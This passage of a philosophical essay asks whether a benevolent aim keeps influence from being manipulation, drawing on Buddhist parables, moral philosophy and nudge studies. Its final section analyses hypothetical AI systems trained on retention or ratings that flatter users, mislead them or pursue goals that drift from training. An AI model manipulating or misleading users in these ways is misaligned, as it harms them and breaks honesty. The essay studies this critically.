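Consent to the method is more difficult, because some techniques work less well on someone who knows exactly what to expect. Grill notes that consent can be open-ended, as when someone hires a professional to manage her finances. Ines could similarly agree to a kind of influence without seeing each message in advance. She might let the guide use photographs of her own parcels and make her regret breaking her plan, but forbid it to tell her anything false or use other people's feelings. If she agreed only to "personalised motivational support", she would know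 almost nothing about what she was accepting.

The right to stop conflicts with the reason for consenting in advance. Research participants may withdraw at any time, but Odysseus would have drowned if his crew had followed that rule. Grill considers it a difficult open question when, and for how long, a person may bind her future self or ask others to bind her. Odysseus's case was unusually easy because his judgment was about to fail for a known cause, the danger was death, and the restraint would end once the ship had passed the island. None of this is true of an evening's shopping. A reasonable compromise would let Ines delay her own exit by a few hours, so that a request made at midnight to leave the programme takes effect at breakfast. The guide must not use guilt on the page where she cancels, because the technique would then interfere with her decision to end it.

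A company may also be tempted to rely on consent that nobody gave. Grill distinguishes an estimate of what a particular person would have chosen, given her own values and past decisions, from an estimate of what any rational and informed person would choose in her position. The first is likely to suit her, while the second ignores her character. A company could easily produce the second kind for Gloria, but it would describe somebody who, unlike her, doesn't care about coats.

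### Approval that the influence itself produces

Suppose the guide runs the exercise on Gloria without asking her. Six months later she has sold the collection, has money in the bank and is grateful. Her gratitude comes from preferences the designer installed, so it doesn't prove he was right, though he may think it does. This is the self-validation problem, in which a change in someone's desires may itself lead them to approve of the change.

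Grill argues that "subsequent consent" isn't really consent, but that it usually indicates the person would have consented if she had been able to, unless she has changed greatly in the meantime. That exception applies when the aim was to change her. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls likewise held that paternalism should follow what is known of a person's more permanent aims, and that the prospect of her later consent does not justify an assault on her convictions and character.

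A small calculation shows how little such approval may prove. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 90% of people approve afterwards when a change in their desires was good for them, and 85% approve when it was bad. Someone who began by thinking that Gloria's change was as likely to be bad as good then learns that she approves. The probability that it was good becomes

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.85) ≈ 0.51

which is hardly more than the 0.50 they started with. A shop's app that gave Ines a passion for clothes and quietened her worries about debt might win approval just as warm.

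Later approval counts for more when the influence could not easily have produced it. If Gloria approves after learning exactly what the exercise did, and can still describe what she used to love about the coats, she is at least comparing the two lives. It would also help to ask people whose old desires returned after the programme, since they remember both states and no longer have the preferences it gave them.

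Which preferences should decide? Suppose Gloria rates a month of collecting coats and a month of saving out of ten. Before the exercise she would give collecting 8 and saving 3, and afterwards she would give them 2 and 7.

| Preferences used as the standard | Leave her alone, and she collects | Run the exercise, and she saves | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her earlier preferences | 8 | 3 | Leave her alone |
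| Her later preferences | 2 | 7 | Run the exercise |
| Whichever preferences she would have at the time | 8 | 7 | Leave her alone |

The last standard lets a designer justify any change by making people pleased enough with the result, though it looks fair because it compares how content she would be in each life. If a stronger version of the exercise made her give saving a 9, the standard would favor using that version.

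Using her earlier preferences prevents this, and it doesn't always favour leaving people as they are. Ines might also rate a month of shopping highly for pleasure, but her earlier preferences include a wish to be rid of the craving. But earlier preferences can rest on ignorance. If Tonya had never questioned her partner's treatment of her, this standard would have favoured Irving helping her stay.

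The natural remedy is to ask what the person would want if she were fully informed about both lives and about how the influence works. This is probably the best of the standards, but somebody has to guess what she would want, and the designer will tend to guess that she would agree with him. She may also be unable to learn some things about the other life without living it, and living it may change her preferences before she can compare the two.

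AI researchers have found the same difficulty in mathematical models. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll and colleagues model a person whose preferences an AI system can change. They show that training methods that treat preferences as fixed can implicitly reward the system for influencing people in ways they may not want. They also compare eight definitions of what a well-behaved system should aim for when preferences change. Each one either permits influence that seems undesirable or makes the system so cautious that it avoids useful influence too. A better definition may exist, but these results suggest that the trouble with Gloria's marks isn't just due to a badly chosen example.

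*Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, an essay on an AI alignment forum, raises the concern that an AI system's kind motives may be too slippery to rely on when they work through human desires that the system can manipulate. The system could then gradually shift a whole society's norms without intending to. The author would like a definition of manipulation robust enough to prevent this, but doesn't claim to have one.

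### Skilful means and the burning house

Buddhist writers have discussed the same problem for about two thousand years, since Buddhism aims to free people from craving and its teachers usually begin with people who don't want to give up their cravings. "Skilful means" (*upāya* in Sanskrit) is the ability to choose whatever teaching or device will help a particular person towards awakening. Its best-known illustration is a parable in the third chapter of the Lotus Sutra, a scripture of Mahāyāna, the dominant Buddhist tradition in East Asia today.

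The Buddha tells a story in which a rich man's house catches fire while his children are playing inside. He warns them, but they don't know what fire is or what danger they are in, and they keep playing. He knows what toys each of them likes, so he calls out that goat-carts, deer-carts and ox-carts are waiting outside the gate. The children rush out and ask for their carts, but he gives each of them the same kind of magnificent carriage instead, drawn by a white ox. The Buddha compares the three carts to three religious paths he has taught, and the carriage to the single path that all three turn out to be.

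The Buddha then asks his disciple Śāriputra whether the father was guilty of falsehood. Śāriputra says no, and the Buddha agrees with his reasons. The father saved the children's lives, which are worth more than any toy. He had decided beforehand to use a device to get them out, so he would not have been guilty even if he had given them no carts. In fact, he gave them more than he promised.

The second reason, which depends on the father's purpose, is surprising. If a man tells his children that there are carts outside when he knows there are none, having planned to say so would normally make it a clearer case of lying. Śāriputra's answer makes better sense if "guilty of falsehood" means guilty of an untruth for which one deserves blame. His verdict then leaves open whether the father manipulated his children. The father chose his words for their effect, by working out what each child craved.

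Stokke's *Paternalistic Lying and Deception* gives another reason to keep the two questions apart. A doctor who lies to a patient about her condition to keep her from becoming depressed deceives her, but it is less clear that the doctor manipulates her. If a doctor greatly exaggerates the risk of blindness to get a patient to sleep and exercise more, she is using the lie to steer him, and Stokke calls this manipulation. The father's promise looks much more like the second lie.

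The father has defences that the guide's designer lacks. He tried an honest warning first, his children were too young to understand it, and there was no time to teach them. A parable in the sutra's sixteenth chapter applies these conditions more loosely. A physician's sons have swallowed poison, and some are so deranged by it that they refuse the antidote. The physician goes abroad and sends word that he has died. Grief brings them to their senses, they take the medicine, and he comes home. The Buddha asks whether anyone could accuse the physician of lying, and his listeners say that nobody could. The cure depends on grief caused by a false belief, but they excuse the physician because the poison had already damaged his sons' judgment.

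### Nanda's nymphs and Prince Abhaya's question

In an older collection, the Udāna of the Pali canon, the Buddha works directly on a desire. In Ireland's translation, *Nanda Sutta*, the story begins with the Buddha's half-brother Nanda telling his fellow monks that he can't endure the religious life and means to give it up. In the Ancient Buddhist Texts translation, *Udāna 3*, his reason is that as he was leaving home, the most beautiful woman in the country looked round at him with her hair half-combed and asked him to come back soon.

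In *Ud 3:2 Nanda (Nanda Sutta)*, the Buddha takes Nanda by the arm and transports him to a heaven where five hundred nymphs attend the king of the gods. He asks who is lovelier, the woman or the nymphs. Nanda answers that beside them she is like "a cauterized monkey with its ears & nose cut off". The Buddha guarantees him the nymphs, and Nanda decides to remain a monk. When the other monks hear of the bargain, they call him a hired man. Ashamed, he withdraws to practise alone and reaches full awakening. When Nanda releases the Buddha from the promise, the Buddha replies that he was released from it the moment Nanda's mind was free.

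The Buddha's guarantee need not be a lie, since the story treats the nymphs as real and nothing in it shows that he would have refused to deliver them. In an example Stokke takes from Danny Scoccia, a father who doubts his teenage son's willpower offers him $50 for each drug test he passes. In Stokke's variation, the father falsely claims that the boy's grandmother has promised the money. The Buddha's guarantee is closer to the father's honest offer, while the promise of carts outside the burning house is closer to the lie about the grandmother. But the Buddha hides the purpose of his offer, which is to get Nanda to stop wanting the nymphs, so he is manipulating Nanda on an account that defines manipulation by hidden purpose. He is probably also manipulating him on Noggle's original account, since he first strengthens a desire that he thinks Nanda would be better off without.

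Nanda's release of the promise is also a clear instance of self-validation. He no longer wants the nymphs, so giving them up is no sacrifice, and he approves of his training by the standards it gave him. His earlier consent doesn't justify the training any better. According to a later commentary, he was ordained on what should have been his wedding day because he was too respectful to refuse when the Buddha asked him. A Buddhist can reply that awakening differs from other changes of desire because it consists in seeing things as they are, so Nanda's later judgment is better informed. This is a good answer for anyone who accepts that claim about awakening, but for everyone else Nanda is in the same position as Gloria.

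A discourse in the Majjhima Nikāya, another collection in the Pali canon, sets a stricter rule for speech. In the translation *To Prince Abhaya*, the leader of a rival order sends the prince to trap the Buddha by asking whether he would ever say things that others find disagreeable. Tan's *Abhaya Rāja,kumāra Sutta* calls this a "double-horned question", because anyone who answers yes or no accepts that the question is fair. If the Buddha says yes, he seems no better than ordinary people, and if he says no, his opponents can remind him that he upset his cousin Devadatta by telling him he was bound for hell.

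The Buddha refuses to give a simple answer. He asks Prince Abhaya, who has a baby on his lap, what he would do if the child put a stick or a pebble in its mouth. Abhaya says he would get it out even if he drew blood, out of sympathy for the child. The Buddha then explains how he decides when to speak, based on whether the words are true, beneficial and agreeable.

| Kind of speech | If it is agreeable | If it is disagreeable |
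|---|---|---|
| True and beneficial | He says it at the right time | He says it at the right time |
| True but not beneficial | He doesn't say it | He doesn't say it |
| Untrue and not beneficial | He doesn't say it | He doesn't say it |
| Untrue but beneficial | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Three yes-or-no properties give eight combinations, but the Buddha goes through only six. The missing two cover statements that are false but beneficial, like the father's at the burning house. The composers may have thought no falsehood could really be beneficial, and so saw nothing to discuss. This fits another discourse in the same collection, in which the Buddha tells his son Rāhula never to lie, even as a joke. Or they may not have considered the question. Either way, nobody can cite the discourse as permission to lie for someone's good, and its most natural reading is that such lies are wrong.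 The example of the baby permits a kind person to cause pain, but not to deceive.

### Who may use skilful means

Modern scholars disagree about whether the Lotus Sutra permits deception. Charles Goodman thinks it does. In a 2011 article on paternalist deception in the sutra, he points out that its examples concern small children and men driven mad by poison, while the Buddha applies the lesson to ordinary adults. Goodman explains this by the Mahāyāna belief that ordinary people are so irrational that they resemble the insane, and he finds some support for that belief in modern psychology. But he doesn't conclude that governments may deceive their citizens, because he thinks politicians are not qualified to use such a power. He allows that some spiritual teachers may be.

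Michael Pye's *Skilful Means* (1978) puts less emphasis on deception. Pye takes the term to describe how Buddhist teaching works in general. A teacher fits the teaching to the hearers, who should let it go once it has helped them. On this reading, the carts stand for provisional teachings, which can help people without being the final truth, as a simplified diagram can. This explains well why the parable is in the sutra. It explains the exchange with Śāriputra less well, because there would be little point in asking whether the father had lied unless he seemed to have done so.

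Damien Keown, in *The Nature of Buddhist Ethics* (1992), accepts that the stories show revered figures breaking moral rules, but denies that they are models for everyone. He distinguishes an everyday sense of skilful means, which stays within the ordinary precepts, from a second sense that belongs to Buddhas and to highly advanced bodhisattvas, who have vowed to seek awakening for the sake of all beings. The *Bodhisattvabhūmi*, a manual for bodhisattvas traditionally attributed to the fourth-century writer Asaṅga, permits a bodhisattva to lie to save many beings from death, imprisonment or mutilation, provided he acts out of compassion. He may not lie to save his own life.

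These writers pair skilful means with wisdom, so compassion alone isn't enough for them. The father knows that the house is on fire and what each child likes, and the Buddha knows how Nanda's mind will develop. The guide's designer may be very compassionate, but he knows only which sentence kept the most users from leaving, not whether Gloria is in danger. The requirement of wisdom is also easy to abuse, since a cult leader who is sure of his own insight will think he meets it, and his followers may well agree once he has changed what they want.

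## Whether the word "manipulation" already carries a moral verdict

A good aim might take the guide's message out of the category by a shorter route, which doesn't depend on how guilt works or on what the designer was thinking:

1. Manipulation is wrongful influence.
2. An influence is not wrongful if its aim is good enough.
3. The guide's aim is good enough.
4. Therefore, the guide's influence is not manipulation.

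The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion must reject a premise. The claim about the guide is the easiest to doubt, because the company could have reminded the user of her own plan instead of making her feel guilty about strangers. But an influencer with a more urgent aim and no honest alternative might be justified, so the definition in the first premise matters more.

A moralised definition of "manipulation" makes wrongness part of the word's meaning, as "murder" means wrongful killing. Someone who kills an attacker in justified self-defence hasn't committed murder. If "manipulation" worked the same way, influencing someone with sufficient justification would never count as manipulation.

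Few philosophers define it like this. Allen Wood argued against doing so in 2014, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his reasons. He thinks moral argument should rest on "objective facts about a situation" that give people reasons to approve or condemn, not on sentiment or unargued intuition. Words like "manipulation", "coercion" and "exploitation" are useful for this only if they refer to such facts. Suppose a critic tells the guide's designer that his message is manipulative. On the moralised definition, she has told him that it is wrong but not why. If she means that it works through unwarranted guilt, they can check whether it does and then argue about how much that matters. The moralised definition also makes it circular to say that the message is wrong because it is manipulation.

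Wood's objection applies only to definitions that contain the verdict itself. A definition can leave the verdict out and still explain why the word sounds bad, by mentioning something people already have reason to dislike, such as deception. The word "lie" can be defined this way. To find out whether a man lied, one needs to know what he said and what he believed. Whether he should have said it is a further question, even though the word counts against him. Most of the accounts of manipulation discussed so far define it in this way too.

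One can reject the moralised definition without treating the word as neutral, as it is when a pilot manipulates the controls of a plane. Some scientists do use it neutrally about people. The evolutionary psychologist David Buss and his colleagues use "manipulation" more or less as a synonym for "influence". In that sense both the feed and the guide manipulate their users, but saying so isn't a criticism of either.

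### The interrogator and the bomb

In another of the encyclopedia's stories about Irving and Tonya, Tonya is a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city and plans to keep quiet until it explodes. Irving is an FBI interrogator. Suppose he falsely tells her that her accomplices have abandoned her and are bargaining for lighter sentences, and he stokes her resentment until she reveals where the bomb is. This looks like a clear case of manipulation, and Irving also seems right to do it. If both impressions are correct, manipulation isn't wrong by definition and, unlike lying in Kant's view, isn't always wrong on balance.

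A defender of the moralised definition could say that Irving tricks Tonya without manipulating her, just as a person who kills in self-defence doesn't murder. But "Irving was right to manipulate her" is an ordinary sentence, while "he was right to murder him" sounds confused. A crook could use Irving's script, word for word, to get a partner to reveal where the stolen money is. It would be odd if only the crook's version were manipulation when the same thing happens in both victims' minds. The defender can insist that people speak loosely about Irving, but then she can't appeal to ordinary speech as evidence that "manipulation" implies wrongdoing.

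Irving aims to benefit the city, not Tonya, so his manipulation isn't paternalistic. The case shows only that an excellent aim of some kind can justify manipulation without changing what it is. The version with the abusive partner is closer to the guide because Irving acts for Tonya's own sake, and many people would also say he manipulated her for a good reason.

### Outweighed or defeated

A good aim can excuse Irving in two ways. It may outweigh a remaining wrong, or it may defeat the presumption that he did wrong. Promises illustrate the difference. A man who misses lunch with a friend because he has to take a child to hospital was right to break his promise but still owes his friend an explanation. A man who promised money to a robber at gunpoint and doesn't pay owes the robber nothing, because breaking that promise wasn't wrong.

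If saving the lives in the city outweighs the wrong of manipulating Tonya, the manipulation was still wrong to some extent, and Irving ought to have used an honest method if one would have worked as well. If the emergency instead defeats the presumption that manipulation is wrong, then manipulating her wasn't wrong at all, and he had no moral reason to prefer the honest method.

Either way, Irving manipulated her, because a wrong has to exist before it can be outweighed, and a presumption against manipulation applies to him only if he is manipulating someone. His benevolent aim could keep his act from counting as manipulation only if the definition includes wrongness, and then the answer depends on how much wrongness the definition requires.

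| What "manipulation" means | A good aim outweighs the wrong | A good aim defeats the presumption |
|---|---|---|
| Influence that is wrong on balance | Not manipulation | Not manipulation |
| Influence that is at least pro tanto wrong | Manipulation | Not manipulation |
| Influence of a certain kind, with no verdict included | Manipulation, but justified | Manipulation, but innocent |

The middle row probably gives the best version of the moralised definition. It can allow that Irving manipulates the terrorist, as long as the lives he saves only outweigh the wrong and don't cancel it. Under that version, a benevolent influencer has to show that nothing counted against what he did, which is much harder than showing that he did more good than harm.

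Marcia Baron has defended a view that combines both ideas. On her view, manipulation is always presumed wrong, but some settings defeat that presumption. Where it isn't defeated, the wrong can still be outweighed. The encyclopedia's examples of defeat are plays that work on the audience's emotions and misdirection in games and sport. Good aims have little to do with either. A footballer who feints to the left is trying to beat the defender, and the feint is innocent because both are playing a game in which people feint. By analogy, the guide's user could defeat the presumption by joining a programme that she knows uses guilt, but the designer's kindness couldn't defeat it.

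Moti Gorin concludes that the depressed patient's doctor does nothing even pro tanto wrong, but this conclusion depends partly on the patient's illness. A more realistic defence of the guide is that the good it does outweighs the wrong. In the made-up test described earlier, the sentence about the other participants kept four more users in every hundred than the plain reminder did, but all hundred had to read a line designed to cause guilt. This might be justified if the exercise does those four a great deal of good and the guilt is slight. The company would still have a reason to look for a reminder that doesn't rely on guilt, and to switch to it once it worked equally well.

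### Features without a boundary

All of this assumes that an influence either is manipulation or isn't. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that the word has no sharp boundary. She associated it with several features, including interfering with rational deliberation, deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness, playing on non-rational impulses, and being unethical. No single feature is necessary or sufficient.

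Ackerman used the term "combinatorial vagueness" for the word "manipulative" because nobody can say exactly which combinations of features make an influence manipulative. "Bald", by contrast, is vague about how few hairs make a man bald. Since being unethical is one of the features on her list, her view keeps part of the moralised definition. If a good aim makes an influence less unethical, it also removes one ground for calling it manipulative, but the other grounds may still be enough.

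On Shlomo Cohen's account, manipulation invites the metaphor of operating a person like a mechanism, and manipulativeness is a matter of degree. In *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor* (Cohen, 2025), he argues that rational persuasion and other kinds of influence are so interwoven that they are often two aspects of the same thing. A doctor's explanation, for instance, comes with a tone of voice and a choice of which fact to mention first. Cohen therefore doubts that people can identify manipulation by contrasting it with rational persuasion.

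Cohen lists ten criteria, and the more of them an influence meets, the closer it is to a typical case of manipulation. The table applies them to the two apps, assuming the guide told its user at the start that it would try to keep her going. Cohen doesn't discuss these cases, and some of the entries are debatable.

| Criterion | Feed case | Guide case |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of intention | To keep her there by working on her feelings | The same |
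| Intensity of the intention | High, since the company tested many messages | The same |
| Getting into her head | The sentence works on her guilt | The same |
| Exploiting a vulnerability | She is tired and finds it hard to leave a group | The same |
| Bypassing or subverting rational control | The guilt is out of proportion to any reason to stay | The same, or slightly less |
| Lack of transparency | She doesn't know why the sentence is there | She knows its purpose but not its method |
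| Effect on her | She loses an hour that she meant to spend asleep | She may lose sleep but makes progress with her plan |
| Done for the influencer's sake | Yes | Mostly not |
| Making her a pawn in the influencer's grand plan | She is one of many users whose time the company sells | Less so, because the plan is partly hers |
| Low expectation of influence in the situation | A friendly goodbye isn't where she expects pressure | She expects encouragement, but not this kind |

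The benevolent aim directly affects whom the influence is meant to benefit. It also makes a better effect on the user more likely and makes her less of a pawn. The differences in transparency and expectation come from what the company told her, and it could have told her the same things for selfish reasons. So the guide is less manipulative than the feed, but it still meets several criteria in full. A good aim can't make an influence non-manipulative just by removing one feature, because no single feature is necessary for manipulation.

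Cohen's examples confirm that, for him, a kind aim doesn't stop an influence from being manipulation. In one, a person sets her alarm clock ten minutes fast to get herself out of bed, then gets her small daughter to change out of pyjamas by telling her that dressing quickly would prove she is "truly a grown up". In another, doctors manipulate patients into accepting important treatment. The alarm clock is an extreme case because the manipulator is also the person who benefits.

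Cohen can more easily call so much behaviour manipulation because he thinks manipulation is "not even typically bad", as the encyclopedia quotes him. He believes it seems bad because people think of its worst examples. Sarah Buss argued along related lines in 2005 that courtship often involves manipulation that the people involved wouldn't want to do without. In *Manipulation and Respect for Persons* (Cohen, 2025), he also denies that manipulating people necessarily disrespects them, although he holds that its essence is treating them as if they were machines. Those two positions are hard to combine for anyone who thinks that treating a person like a machine is itself disrespectful. But the mother with the pyjamas seems to treat her daughter a little like a machine briefly without respecting her any less.

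A graded account fits the common reaction that the guide is "a bit manipulative" better than any yes-or-no definition does. But a list of ten criteria doesn't determine how much each one counts. Someone who cares mostly about whom the influence is meant to benefit will judge the guide nearly innocent, while someone who cares mostly about the exploitation of tiredness will judge it about as manipulative as the feed. Cohen answers that people recognise manipulation by a kind of perception, which determines which combinations of features qualify. This is plausible for clear cases, but in disputed ones, what people perceive may depend on whether they like the influencer's aim.

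### Whether the label does any moral work

Sophie Gibert thinks philosophers can answer the important moral questions about manipulation without defining it. In a 2023 paper she argues that manipulation is never wrong just because it is manipulation. When it is wrong, its wrongness is "nothing over and above the wrong of infringing other rights" of the person manipulated. Anne Barnhill suggests that people working in applied ethics identify the feature that made someone complain of manipulation and ask whether influence of that sort is a problem.

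If Gibert is right, the dispute over what to call the guide's message matters much less. The company would need to ask which of the user's rights it might be infringing. If it used data without permission to work out when she was most tired, it violated her privacy. If nobody else was there, it deceived her. If she signed up for encouragement on terms that excluded guilt, it broke an agreement. A benevolent aim does little to excuse any of these, and much less than the user's permission would, since a kind person can also read someone's diary or break a contract.

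But suppose the company used no private data, the sentence is true and the terms of use don't mention guilt. If the message is still wrong, Gibert has to name the right it infringes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as a challenge to her view, which requires every clear case of wrongful manipulation to violate some right that people have independent reason to believe in. A right not to be manipulated, such as the legal one Cass Sunstein proposes, wouldn't meet this condition, because it would make the manipulation itself the wrong.

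Some cases are easier for Gibert than others. The physician who lets her patient see that she will be upset with him doesn't lie or threaten, but medical ethics recognises a right to decide about one's treatment without undue pressure. The nurse who flirts with her patient may infringe the same right. A person closing an app has no equally well-established protection. Gibert could appeal to a right to mental integrity, which philosophers have recently begun to discuss, but she would have to show that it forbids the guide's sentence and permits a photograph of a famine that moves its viewers. Drawing that line would mean settling much of what a definition of manipulation was supposed to settle. She could also conclude that the guide's message, with all those suppositions in place, isn't wrong, which isn't an absurd view of mild guilt about an exercise that the user signed up for.

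### How people apply the word

Philosophers on every side appeal to what people would naturally call manipulation, so evidence about how people actually use the word would help. To gather it, researchers could keep the technique fixed, vary only the aim, and ask people separately whether the influence is manipulation and whether it is acceptable.

The best-known evidence comes from Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers (2017), in *On the misplaced politics of behavioural policy interventions*. They described five nudges to 462 American adults, including automatic enrolment and telling people what others do. They randomly paired each nudge with an example of its use. A participant might read that officials could tell people what others do in order to get more poor people to take up food assistance, or to get more rich people to claim a tax break. Participants were explicitly told to set the example aside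 and rate the technique "as a general approach to public policy".

They didn't manage to set it aside. Liberals and conservatives each rated the same technique more favourably when the example matched their own politics. Three further experiments varied which president's administration had enforced a pension law, and repeated the test on government officials and city mayors, using examples of policies. The table gives the estimated size of the bias towards one's own side at each end of the political scale, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's ratings were spread.

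| Participants | What varied | "Very liberal" | "Very conservative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 462 US adults | Liberal or conservative policies | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| 355 US adults | Obama's or Bush's administration | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 107 senior state and local officials | Food assistance or tax breaks | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| 48 US mayors | Lessons on safe sex or on intelligent design | 0.86 | 1.00 |

These differences are substantial, but the evidence for some is weaker than for others. The largest estimates come from the 48 mayors, where the pattern could more easily be due to chance (*P* = 0.079). In the experiment about the two presidents, the result was borderline (*P* = 0.05) and weakened (*P* = 0.12) when the researchers put back 73 people who already knew the law. Two experiments also included descriptions without a policy or president, and political views didn't predict how people rated those descriptions.

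Tannenbaum and colleagues conclude that people find nudges more unethical, coercive and manipulative when they dislike the goal. However, their figures don't measure the use of "manipulative" separately, because they average the answers to six questions about how far participants supported and opposed the technique and how ethical, unethical, coercive and manipulative it was. The six answers were closely correlated (Cronbach's alpha, which measures this and has a maximum of 1, was between 0.87 and 0.89). That could be because people use "manipulative" mainly to express disapproval, or because they have a separate idea of manipulation but answer every question unfavourably when they dislike a policy.

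The aims in these experiments also differ from a benevolent aim as defined here. A conservative who opposes food assistance can still believe that its supporters mean well by the poor. The studies show that agreeing with a goal affects how people judge the means, which is a reason to be wary of relying on perceptions of manipulation in disputed cases. They don't show how people would judge a kind influencer and a selfish one who used the same trick.

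*Steps towards understanding perceived manipulation in environmental government communication* (Dekker, 2024), a master's thesis, comes closer to separating the two questions. Dekker had 100 Dutch respondents judge an invented campaign that used social norms to change how people use energy, and measured how manipulative they found it separately from how acceptable they found it. The thesis found no difference in either judgment between a campaign from the government and one from an energy company. People may trust a company's motives less, but the source is only an indirect sign of the aim, which the thesis didn't vary. The sample was also small enough that the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, and it was a convenience sample of mostly well-educated people.

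Dekker also varied whether the campaign gave reasons for its goal. Leaving them out made its makers seem more indifferent and more covert, but it didn't make the campaign seem more manipulative. Yet respondents who thought the makers indifferent, or thought the campaign bypassed people's reasoning, tended to find it more manipulative. That correlation seems to support Michael Klenk's account, on which manipulators don't care whether they reveal reasons (Klenk was one of the thesis's supervisors), but it may have arisen because people who disliked the campaign rated it badly on everything. The experimental result supports his account less well.

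Moral judgments could also affect what people call manipulation indirectly, by changing whether they think an influence was intentional. In philosopher Joshua Knobe's 2003 survey, a company chairman starts a programme purely for profit, knowing that it will also affect the environment. When the effect was harmful, 82% of people said that he harmed the environment intentionally, but when it was beneficial, only 23% said that he helped it intentionally. *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, by Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder, repeated the experiment with a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany and again found a difference. If people think that manipulation must be intentional, they may be more likely to see intention in the feed, whose results they dislike, than in the guide. Neither survey asked about manipulation, so this is only a conjecture.

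No known experiment varies only whether an influencer means to benefit the person, then asks separately whether the influence is manipulation and whether it is acceptable. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025), a research agenda, still lists how people distinguish manipulation from other influence as an open question. An experiment could have half the participants read about the feed and half about the guide, then ask everyone both questions. If participants rated the guide much more acceptable than the feed but equally manipulative, ordinary speakers would be using the word as Wood recommends. If they rated the guide both more acceptable and less manipulative, the moralised definition would gain some support, although the researchers would have to rule out the general dislike that may have affected the earlier studies.

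Even a clear result wouldn't settle what manipulation is. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* describes a hypothetical AI system that changes its users' opinions about what counts as manipulation. If those opinions were the only standard, the system could stop manipulating people just by getting them to call its influence something else.

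## Whose aim counts when an AI system does the influencing

So far, each of the two apps has had a designer who knows that its sentence works through guilt and keeps it for that reason. Without such a designer, it is harder to say whose aim the sentence serves. Suppose the guide's company replaces its fixed messages with a language model that writes a new reply to every user who says she is leaving, and the company trains the model on how many of them stay. Nobody chooses the sentences any more, and perhaps only the user reads the one she gets.

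### Four candidates for the aim

The aim of such a reply could mean at least four things. The company's mission is what the organisation exists to do. The designer's purpose is what the people who built this feature wanted from it. The training objective is the number that training increases. Finally, the trained system may have a goal of its own, in the minimal sense that its behaviour reliably brings about some result, even in situations its training didn't cover.

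| Candidate | What it might be for the guide | Where to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Company's mission | Helping people get their spending under control | The company's charter and public statements |
| Designer's purpose | Getting more people through the first week | Planning documents and the designer's own account |
| Training objective | The share of users still there five minutes after a reply | The training code and data |
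| Trained system's goal | Perhaps that same share, or something that went along with it in training | Tests of how the system behaves when circumstances change |

*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) similarly suggests that one can impute an intention to an AI system from its designers, the product or service, the user, or foreseeable effects. It acknowledges that foreseeable effects may reflect negligence rather than intention.

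Retention is only a proxy for the guide's mission. If the guide congratulated a user on getting over her craving and let her leave, it would have done its job but lowered its retention score.

Training on user ratings would replace this fault with another. Ines has just bought a coat and asks the guide whether that was so bad. She might give "You deserved a treat" five stars and a gentle reminder of her debts only two. If so, the training makes flattering replies more common, even though everyone at the company wants her out of debt.

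The trained system's goal can also differ from the training objective. If most of the training data came from group sessions, in which users stayed after replies that mentioned other participants, the model may keep mentioning other people to someone doing the exercise alone. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) cites experiments in which systems that had scored perfectly in training pursued different goals in unfamiliar environments.

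The training algorithm receives only numbers, and the same numbers from a video company would produce the same model. The guide's mission affects what users read only if somebody acts on it, for example by reading a sample of replies each week and retraining the model when the replies are exploitative. This checking is what protects users, and a selfish company that feared lawsuits might check just as carefully.

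### Three messages and one score

In a hypothetical test, an app tries three messages on people who are about to leave, then asks them what they thought the message meant. The first says another item is ready if they want it. The second says most people stay for the next one, and the third says the next one is exactly what they need.

| Message | Users who stay | Users misled | Score at weight 1 | Score at weight 2 |
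|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 22% | 2% | 20 | 18 |
| Second | 31% | 10% | 21 | 11 |
| Third | 38% | 30% | 8 | −22 |

A company that chooses by retention alone picks the third message, whether the next item is a video or a step in an exercise against compulsive shopping. To get a different result, it has to include the misled users in the score:

score = share who stay − weight × share misled

The weight is the number of departures the company would accept to avoid misleading one user. The third message wins at any weight below 0.35, the second wins between 0.35 and 1.125 (though only narrowly at a weight of 1), and the first wins above 1.125.

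A benevolent company may well set the weight too low. If it believes that every evening spent on the exercise does people a great deal of good, it will be very reluctant to lose anyone. At a weight of 0.3, it sends the third message, which misleads 30% of users. A video company that expects angry complaints might set the weight at 2 and send the first message. The belief that staying is good for users is relevant to how much staying is worth, but it doesn't settle what the company may do to keep them. If a fixed limit rules out any message that misleads more than 5% of users, the company can send only the first, however valuable it thinks staying is.

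Both remedies require the company to find out who was misled. This is harder than counting who stayed, because the app records departures automatically, while someone has to ask users what they believed. If the company counts complaints instead, the score will favour messages that mislead people without their noticing.

### Whether a system without intentions can manipulate anyone

Suppose the third message wins and nobody at the company considers why it works. One view is that the software can't have manipulated the users, because manipulation requires an intention. Noggle's original definition and Marcia Baron's both include this requirement. If a language model has no intentions, only people can manipulate, and the model is their tool.

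This view keeps responsibility with people, but on Noggle's definition it also implies that a designer who lets a model choose the sentence and never thinks about guilt has not manipulated anyone.

Jessica Pepp and her co-authors drop the requirement that manipulation involve an intention. In *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, a Cardiff University blog post, they use Instagram's algorithm as an example and accept that dropping the requirement isn't enough by itself. In their counterexample, someone gives a man called Daniel a sudden desire to get drunk and relive the early excitement of a past relationship. This could happen if a stranger walked past humming the couple's favourite song. The influence bypasses Daniel's rational decision-making, but the person hasn't manipulated him. Pepp and her co-authors are optimistic that a revised definition can include the algorithm and exclude cases like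 Daniel's.

One way to revise it would be to ask why the influence is there. The stranger would have hummed the same tune whatever it did to Daniel, but an engagement recommender shows a post because similar posts have held people's attention before. Likewise, the trained guide mentions the other participants because such replies kept users from leaving, and this is true whatever the company's mission is. On this looser notion of manipulation, the guide manipulates its users if the recommender does, provided both influences also bypass people's reasoning.

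Sven Nyholm, a philosopher of technology, thinks that technologies can relate to people in manipulation-like ways, and that teams of humans and technologies can manipulate people. He draws on Baron's account, and her conditions seem to fit such teams well. The people supply the aim of keeping users, and they are reckless if they release the system without caring how it does this. A company of kind people could therefore be part of a manipulative team.

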